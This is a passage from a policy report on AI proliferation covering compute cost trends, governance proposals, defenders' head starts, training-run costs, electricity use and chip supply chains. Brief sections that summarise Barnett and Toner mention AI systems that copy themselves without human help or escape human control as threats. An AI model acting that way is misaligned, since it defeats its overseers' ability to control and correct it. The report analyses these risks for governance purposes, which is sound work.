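where i is the developer's spending in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better methods improve f_a, so the same money keeps buying more. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in a standard test with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5.

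As AI training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys better performance, so the actors with the most money reach new abilities first (the performance effect).

Suppose a large developer can spend $1 billion on a training run, a mid-sized company $100 million and a research group $1 million. Suppose also that a model with some dangerous ability X would cost $5 billion to train today. These figures are invented, but the three kinds of actor come from the paper, as do the assumptions that budgets stay fixed and that everyone benefits equally from each gain.

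| Tenfold gains so far | Cost of a model with X | Who can afford it | What it would have cost at the start to match the large developer's $1 billion run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $5 billion | Nobody | $1 billion |
| One | $500 million | Large developer | $10 billion |
| Two | $50 million | Large developer, company | $100 billion |
| Three | $5 million | Large developer, company | $1 trillion |
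| Four | $500,000 | All three | $10 trillion |

After the first gain, only the large developer has X. The company gets it after the second gain and the research group after the fourth. By then the large developer has 2,000 times the compute that X requires, and may have found abilities that nobody else has. It still has only ten times as much compute as the company.

The value of a tenfold advantage in compute depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leader gains almost nothing from further improvement and everyone else catches up. Even a slight lead can be worth a lot when one side's gain is the other's loss, as in financial trading.

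Budgets don't stay fixed. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. Leading developers also keep their best methods secret, and both higher spending and secrecy widen their lead. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief steals them, the research group needs only enough hardware to run the model and doesn't have to wait for four gains.

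Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers deals with the most severe risks "at least for a time". The 2024 paper on governing AI through large chip clusters, which Heim also co-wrote, reaches much the same conclusion.

### Rules written for big clusters

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, argues that regulators have mostly planned for the early rows of that table. It contrasts two sets of assumptions. Under "Big Compute", capable models need enormous clusters, which are few and easy to find, and regulators can use training compute to tell in advance which models deserve scrutiny. Under "Proliferation", capable models are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect.

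Kembery traces the change to five developments, abbreviated as SHADOW: small models, hidden models that escape reporting rules, augmented models, decentralised computing and open-weight models. Of these, decentralised computing mattered least when Kembery was writing. Akash, an online market for spare computing power, offered 85 Nvidia A100 chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400.

Augmented models are probably the most awkward for a regulator, because users can improve a finished model with better prompts, extra software or a little more training. Kembery cites an estimate that such techniques can match the gain from 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1 percent of the cost. A model that was harmless on release may therefore become dangerous later, although its training compute hasn't changed. Kembery prefers the term "high-water mark" to "frontier" because the older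 models below it remain relevant. Once someone has published a technique for improving them, nobody can withdraw it.

### Losing the option to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks what could stop governments from restraining AI if they later decided they had to. He has in mind states banning training above a compute threshold and gathering AI chips into monitored data centres. He lists fifteen ways governments could lose this option and rates how hard each would be to undo.

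| Reversibility | Pathways |
| --- | --- |
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and heavier use of inference; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can run and copy themselves without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many small clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
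| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Algorithmic progress gradually weakens the regime. As dangerous models take less compute to train, governments have to lower the threshold and monitor smaller clusters, until perhaps a single consumer graphics card is enough to train one. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At those rates, the cost of reaching that capability would take between seven months and a little over two years to fall tenfold, even if chips got no cheaper. The research group in the example would get X between 20 months and about six years after the large developer.

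Developing a dangerous model may be enough to lose control of it, even if the developer never releases it. Training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do enormous harm itself or substantially help build one that could, for instance by automating AI research.

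Barnett sees no clear points of no return, and governments may realize they have passed one only afterwards. He therefore advises them to act early by locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor what chips are doing, requiring developers to report new capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. These measures would not halt AI development, and he considers their cost relatively small.

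The argument for acting early is good where waiting can do permanent damage and an early measure can be repealed. But most of the proposed measures concern chips, while the pathways Barnett rates almost impossible to reverse mostly concern knowledge and copied software. Tracking chips would not slow algorithmic progress, though it would gain time by limiting who can exploit that progress. The measures would also burden some people more than others. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering these buyers to cloud services, which would take away much of the independence that advocates of small systems want.

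### When defenders have the stronger model

A capability may stop being dangerous before it becomes cheap. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their strongest models to find software flaws before anyone exploits them with weaker models. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than any public model at finding and exploiting flaws.

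Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared firms in the programme with Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws in their software, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share then fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms.

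Mosk infers that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. That is plausible, but the share of flaws that were exploited fell because the total grew, while the number exploited did not change. The figures are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that anyone suffered fewer attacks. Mosk also had no data on whether users installed the fixes.

Results were less encouraging for open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 that had been patched, according to its public dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), a computer security site. Some delay is normal because the industry usually keeps a new flaw private for 90 days, and Anthropic warns that disclosures lag behind what its models can find. But five months into the programme, VulnCheck, a security company,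 counted only 202 fixes, or 0.8 percent of everything the models had found. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people still had to check and pass on each report.

Earlier security tools are precedents for a better outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, point out that free automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and are now used mainly for defence. They accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and will need investment.

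Biological attacks may be harder to defend against. As Pilz and colleagues note, even an excellent protein-prediction model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model. Defenders can still make an attack difficult to carry out, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works whatever model the attacker used. So giving defenders a few months with a better model can make an old capability much less dangerous, but only if there are weaknesses they can fix and they have enough staff to do it.

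### How much warning the lead gives

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She thinks limiting who can reach the frontier may be feasible, but compares trying to permanently restrict a fixed capability to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually anyone with a large plot of land would come under scrutiny, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She would accept modest delays to lengthen the buffer, but would put most of the effort into using that time to adapt.

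In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier at hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models what a head start is worth. Selected defenders get a model immediately and the public gets it after a period of τ years. Meanwhile, well-equipped attackers try to steal, copy or build a substitute. The head start helps only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before the attackers succeed and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year and attackers succeed at a rate of λ, the probability of this is

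μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline value for λ is 0.95, which means attackers need a little over a year on average. If defenders need six months on average and the public release also comes after six months, the probability is 52 percent. Delaying the release to a year raises it to 64 percent. Keeping the release at six months but halving the defenders' average time to three months raises it to 74 percent. The inputs are assumptions, but the results illustrate why faster patching can help more than a longer delay.

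Withholding a model also delays some people more than others. A foreign intelligence service may soon find a substitute, while a small hospital or an amateur criminal may not. Commey therefore finds no general answer to whether models should be withheld, since public release can help defenders who had no other way to get the capability but also helps opportunistic attackers in the same position.

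Dangerous capabilities may sometimes appear without warning. Toner concedes that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A dangerous capability could also first appear in a small specialised model, outside the companies that regulators are watching. Pilz and colleagues point to an early version of AlphaFold, which took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

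Toner doesn't expect adaptation to be enough if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she is much less confident that it would help against AI systems that escape human control. Loss of control is a large part of what worries Barnett, so the two disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Toner's case for adaptation is strongest for misuse by people, where societies have long experience of adapting to new tools.

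### Wide access and concentrated power

Even when a capability is kept scarce, someone still has it. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that keeping it scarce would require governments to license model releases and restrict open weights, and that the next powerful technology would bring the same demands. They expect this to expand state power permanently, and they think the controls would be brittle, since one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat them while society was unprepared. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues likewise urge more work on adaptation, because controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

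Companies can ration access too. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and Mosk warns that such choices make software more secure in some countries than in others.

Those who would restrict access reply that spreading a tool is different from sharing power. Kembery observes that democracy is a way of making decisions, and that a democratic public might well vote to restrict a dangerous tool. The forum post *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* points out that governments largely controlled cryptography until cheap computers put it within everyone's reach. This turned out well because encryption mainly protects people, but if cheap computers had made codes easier to break instead, losing control would have been a disaster. In the comments, the author proposes keeping the most powerful AI in a single government project and dividing authority within it, as states do with nuclear weapons, so that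 no small group could misuse it.

The performance effect makes wide access a weaker protection than its defenders hope. When the research group gets X, the large developer is still far ahead, so the group is somewhat less dependent on its suppliers but still less powerful than the developer. The proposal for a single project also has a gap. A divided chain of command might restrain a government, but private companies run today's leading projects.

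## What a very large training run takes in money, electricity and chips

All three positions assume that only a few developers can afford a very large training run. The chip time for one final run costs very roughly $1 billion, which many large companies could afford. But the research leading up to it costs several times as much, and frontier developers also sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity. Electricity is a small part of the cost, but it matters a lot to the places that supply it.

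### The price of one run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run from the number of operations:

cost = training compute ÷ useful operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

A chip's useful operations per hour are its peak speed per second, times 3,600, times its utilisation, the fraction of peak speed it reaches in practice. Each H800 chip that DeepSeek used has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25 percent utilisation, it performs 8.9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour.

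| | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation | 3.7 million | 562 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $7.4 million | $1.1 billion |
| Cost at 35 percent utilisation and $1.50 an hour | $4.0 million | $0.6 billion |
| Cost at 15 percent utilisation and $3 an hour | $18.5 million | $2.8 billion |

The last two rows use the ends of the ranges that Denain and Wu assume for utilisation and price. The highest cost is almost five times the lowest, even though the number of operations is fixed.

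DeepSeek's own figure of under $6 million is lower than the example's $7.4 million because its chips averaged about 340 trillion operations per second in pre-training, while the example assumes 247 trillion, or 25 percent utilization. The company reports using 2.788 million chip-hours in all, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

Electricity use gives a rough check on the figure for Grok 4. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.31 terawatt-hours for the run. A cluster of H100s draws about 1.25 kilowatts per chip before cooling, so that would power about 250 million chip-hours, less than half of what the formula gives. To finish in that time, the chips would have had to reach 57 percent of their 16-bit peak, near the top of the usual range, or do part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic. At $2 per chip-hour,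 the run would have cost about $500 million. The chip time therefore probably cost between $500 million and $1.1 billion, and neither estimate is precise enough to narrow the range much further.

Future runs of the same size could cost more, because developers now put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for that stage, since the model spends much of it generating answers. If half of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run were reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilisation, and the other half ran at 25 percent, the total cost would be almost $2 billion.

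The formula also prices chips as if every developer rented them. xAI trained Grok 4 at its own data centre in Memphis, Colossus 1, which had the computing power of about 200,000 H100s in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. At the top price of $40,000 each, that many H100s would cost $8 billion, excluding buildings and power. But a run of 562 million chip-hours would occupy them for less than four months, and the owner could use them for years afterwards. The rental figure is therefore a better measure of what one run uses up, although an owner has to raise an amount closer to the purchase price before starting.

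### The research behind the run

Before a final run, a developer spends computing power on small experiments, on generating training data and on models it never releases. Denain and Wu compared this spending at three companies. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the documents they published when listing their shares in January 2026.

| | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
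| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 percent | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 percent | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 percent | about $27 million |

MiniMax's share is higher partly because of one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2 percent, but that figure is too low because the research total still includes work on them. All three figures are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of computing operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

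These shares show why it is misleading to compare one company's research budget with the cost of another's final run, as is often done. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion for a year of research by DeepSeek's $5.6 million for one final run gives a ratio of about 900. Counting only OpenAI's final runs lowers the ratio to about 90, though that still compares several models with one. If DeepSeek's final run was as large a share of its research spending as at the other three companies, the computing power to develop V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million. That is a guess based on three companies, but it is a better figure to compare with OpenAI's budget.

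A company that follows the leaders may need less research, because it can copy what worked. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. The question is still open because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

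### What Anthropic spends and what it has promised

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best recent view of a frontier developer's costs. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). The third-quarter expense was $9.86 billion, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, which brought the nine-month total to $18.8 billion (Sean, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, 2026). The company spent $433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth since then at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI has still been spending more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 (quoted in Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

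Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit of $974 million in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company blames the loss mainly on its short-term compute contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones. The short-term contracts came to $5.0 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Chip-hour prices across the industry had also risen by about 30 percent by May 2026, so the $2 in the worked example now looks low for anyone who hasn't booked ahead. At $3 an hour, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP costs $1.7 billion.

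Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it has spent so far. Its commitments, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion at the latest count, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Other reports give much smaller totals because they count different contracts.

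| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion of contracts in the October prospectus, plus $125 billion to $150 billion of further capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| About $800 billion | A reader's rounded total from the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
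| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

These totals overlap, so they can't be added together. The $895.4 billion includes the minimum payments to the three cloud companies but leaves out the further capacity in Forlini's total, which Sean identifies as Google chips. A total that included everything would be more than $1 trillion.

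These contracts pay for serving customers as well as for training, so the sums are not the price of a training run. But the $70.7 billion due within a year is about sixty times the estimated cost of the Grok 4 run, which suggests that a competitor would gain little by raising only enough money for one run. Anthropic is also betting on demand, because it must pay the cloud minimums even if it leaves the capacity idle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring, and that it plans around a pessimistic growth forecast, at about the 10th percentile.

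### Electricity for training and for use

Ostrovsky compares the energy for Grok 4's final run with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The comparison holds only if it includes all forms of energy, such as petrol and heating fuel. The run's 0.31 terawatt-hours would cover the electricity use of about 29,000 American homes for a year. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would have taken about 3.5 gigawatt-hours excluding cooling, nearly 90 times less.

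The electricity to train Grok 4 would cost $47 million to $62 million at 15 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly the average American price since 2000. That is about 5 percent of the higher estimate of the run's cost and about 10 percent of the lower one. Developers who can pay for the chips can usually pay for the power, as Ostrovsky argues, but getting enough power to one site is harder.

At 1.25 kilowatts each, 200,000 H100s draw about 250 megawatts before cooling. Meta expects to open the first phase of a 1.7-gigawatt data centre by early 2028. One gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. The power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled each year, and if that trend continues, a frontier run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest American power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts. Developers could spread that demand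 by training one model across several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable.

Power capacity at the largest AI data centres has grown more slowly than computing capacity because chips have become more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold growth a year), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven (about 3.3-fold). The difference matches the institute's separate estimate that AI chips do about 40 percent more work per unit of energy each year.

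AI-focused data centres used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 0.5 percent of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency figures reported by Our World in Data. All data centres together used 485 terawatt-hours. In its central projection, the agency projects that AI will use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, three times as much as in 2025, though some critics think the agency is too cautious.

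Our World in Data concludes that inference probably uses most of AI's electricity, noting that Grok 4's final training run used only 0.2 percent of AI's total for 2025. But counting only the final run leaves out the other electricity used in training. If the final run accounted for a tenth of the electricity xAI used for research, that research used about 2 percent of the total, and 25 programmes of the same size would use half. The conclusion still seems right, because so few developers work on that scale.

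Companies that build AI models can spend more on computing for R&D than on inference, which is running the finished models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. In the first three quarters of that year, MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference. This can be true even if most of the world's AI computing power goes to inference, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only about 20 to 30 percent of the working total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other companies' models, or systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see.

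### Whether efficiency lowers the total

If people used a fixed amount of AI, chips that became 40 percent more energy-efficient each year would cut its electricity use by almost 30 percent a year. But efficiency can also lead people to use more AI, and the rebound effect is the part of the saving that this extra use cancels. Luccioni and colleagues warn of the Jevons paradox, in which use grows so much that total electricity use rises.

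Total electricity use has certainly risen. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025 while energy efficiency improved 1.4-fold, which implies that electricity use about doubled. Software has also become more efficient, but developers have kept adding chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a recent year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do almost 80 percent more agent work.

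A rebound requires that efficiency caused the growth, which is harder to show. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) attributes the rising spending on compute to a "classic Jevons Paradox", with use growing faster than costs fall. But if all the growth in 2025 were rebound, the extra use would have been about five times the expected saving. Much of the growth must have other causes, such as better models and investors' willingness to pay for data centres before they earn anything.

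Anthropic's accounts show the same pattern. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion. Average prices therefore fell by about 3 percent, while usage, valued at the old prices, rose by about half. Such a small price cut can hardly explain so much extra use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) informally estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the number the world can serve grows three- to fourfold.

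Efficiency may still have added to AI's electricity use by making new kinds of use affordable. A typical chatbot query takes about 0.3 watt-hours, while an agent that reasons through a task can take about 50. Few people would give agents such work if each token cost what it did a few years ago. There is strong evidence that efficiency has not reduced AI's total electricity use so far, but much weaker evidence on how much of the increase it caused.

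### Local effects

Data centres use only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, but that use is concentrated in a few places. They use more than 20 percent of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's.

Some American homeowners blame AI for higher electricity bills, but the evidence is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study which found that states with many data centres often had smaller price rises than the national average between 2020 and 2025. A grid with spare capacity can spread its fixed costs over more customers. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76 percent in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Other observers blame the grid operator's poor forecasts, since prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres.

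xAI powered its Colossus 1 site with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby parts of Memphis after xAI installed the turbines. The harm came from how xAI supplied the power, and a developer can avoid it by connecting to an existing grid.

### Where the chips come from

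A developer that rents Nvidia chips depends on a chain of companies. Nvidia designs the chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan with machines from ASML. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, make nearly all of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. A cloud provider then installs the chips and supplies the power. This concentration makes chips useful to regulators, but it also leaves developers exposed if one of these companies fails to deliver.

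Anthropic has tried to reduce this exposure by using chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Forlini reports that the company spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip. Nvidia's competitors now supply chips on a large scale. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

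Using chips from four designers protects Anthropic against one designer's prices or delays. It gives much less protection against trouble at TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips of all four, or at the three memory companies. Cloud providers can also fall behind. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract that Microsoft hasn't delivered, which limits its financial risk but doesn't prevent training delays. Leasing its own data centres should make it less dependent on cloud companies, although Broadcom, Google and Amazon may also finance its infrastructure.

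Chinese developers have fewer alternatives. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to have licences for their advanced chips, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Unnamed sources quoted by *The Business Times* in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants.

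China's main domestic alternative to American chips is Huawei's Ascend. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A comparison of two sites is little guide to each country's total capacity, but it suggests how far a Chinese developer would have to scale back a training run that needs everything in one place. Anthropic can move work between different American designers' chips, but a single American decision can cut a Chinese developer off from all of them.

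Even the developers with the most computing power may struggle to keep expanding it at the present rate. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their supply grew fourfold a year from a 20 percent share while the world's grew threefold, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry produces chips. The industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output.

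### What a smaller model still depends on

A smaller model weakens these dependences at different points, depending on whether someone is training it or running it.

| Dependence | Training a model like Qwen3-8B | Running it on one's own computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer | Remains, usually Nvidia | Weaker, since consumer chips from several companies will do |
| Chip factory | Remains | Remains until the buyer has the chip |
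| High-bandwidth memory | Remains | Gone, since consumer graphics cards use other memory |
| Cloud provider | Weaker, lasting months rather than years | Gone |

By the cost formula, training Qwen3-8B took about 1.9 million chip-hours, or $3.8 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer could do this with 1,000 data-centre chips in about 80 days. The developer wouldn't need a giant site or contracts that run into the 2030s, and could choose among many cloud providers. But the chips are the same kind that frontier developers use, so a shortage or an export ban can still stop the run.

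An individual or a small organisation can run the finished model with only a consumer graphics card and a copy of the weights. A company that serves the same model to millions of people still needs a great many chips and somewhere to house them.

A model trained on a small budget can still be too large for most users to run without a cloud provider. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding DeepSeek-V3's parameters would take at least 17 of those chips at two bytes per parameter, or nine at one byte.

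## How smaller models are made capable

Developers have six main ways to get more capability from a limited budget, and most small models combine several of them. A developer can train a small model on far more text than its size seems to call for, use more computation on each answer, run only part of a network at a time, store the parameters less precisely, retrain a model for a single task, or teach it with a stronger model. Some of these methods rely on a large training run that someone else has paid for, and using more computation on each answer lowers training costs but makes every answer more expensive.

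### The Chinchilla result

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to balance model size against the amount of training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size. With ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times bigger and used 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase.

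Part of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how far the training program moves the parameters at each step and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues reduced it on the same schedule in every run, whatever the run's length. This made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the estimate of how much text a bigger model needs.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, which was more than 7 points higher than Gopher's score.

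They summarised their runs in a formula for the model's prediction error:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the error added by having too few parameters and too little training text. For a fixed product of N and D, the error is lowest when 1 percent more parameters would reduce it as much as 1 percent more text. If α and β are equal, which is roughly true, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives a set of values, α = 0.35 and B = 2.85A, that makes this ratio 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb most developers know.

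### Training a small model for longer

The Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises the cost of training but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. A company that expects many users can save money overall by training a smaller model on much more text, which researchers call overtraining. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, more than 200 times the Chinchilla ratio.

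The Chinchilla formula gives an idea of what the developer gives up. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, and E = 1.69, it predicts:

| | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Predicted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher, 280 billion parameters | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
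| 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |

The 8-billion-parameter model has a larger penalty for size and a smaller one for text, so its predicted error is almost the same as Chinchilla's. In practice it would probably do somewhat worse. For *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues trained 47 models, using up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The error kept falling, but more slowly than curves fitted to ordinary runs predict.

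Suppose the two models are equally good. The small one takes 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP more to train. But at two operations per parameter, it uses 2 × (70 − 8) billion, or 1.24 × 10^11, fewer operations for every token served. It therefore uses less compute in total once it has served more than about 1.1 trillion tokens.

| Tokens served | Total for 70 billion parameters | Total for 8 billion parameters |
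| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 1.1 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 100 trillion | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A popular model can pass the break-even point of 1.1 trillion tokens in about half a day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that Tencent's Hunyuan Hy4-preview handled 14.7 trillion tokens in one week, or about 2.1 trillion a day, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

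Overtraining doesn't remove the need for a large run. The small model in the example took 22 percent more compute to train than the big one, and more than ten times as much text. A developer who expects few users should stay closer to the Chinchilla ratio.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, compared models with the compute for training and the compute for use both fixed. With the same training compute, they could train a 37-million-parameter model on about 115 billion tokens or a 455-million-parameter model at roughly the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. The smaller model took less compute to run, so it got about 27 tries at each question and the larger one about two. On LAMBADA, which tests guessing the last word of a passage, the smaller model got at least one try right 49.9 percent of the time and the larger one 27.3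 percent. Overtrained models also did better on the other seven tasks, although both kinds scored close to zero on several. All the models had under a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the sizes people use. Roberts and colleagues also note that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but theirs kept their lead after fine-tuning.

### Spending more on each answer

The small model won on LAMBADA partly because it had more tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

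1 − (1 − p)^k

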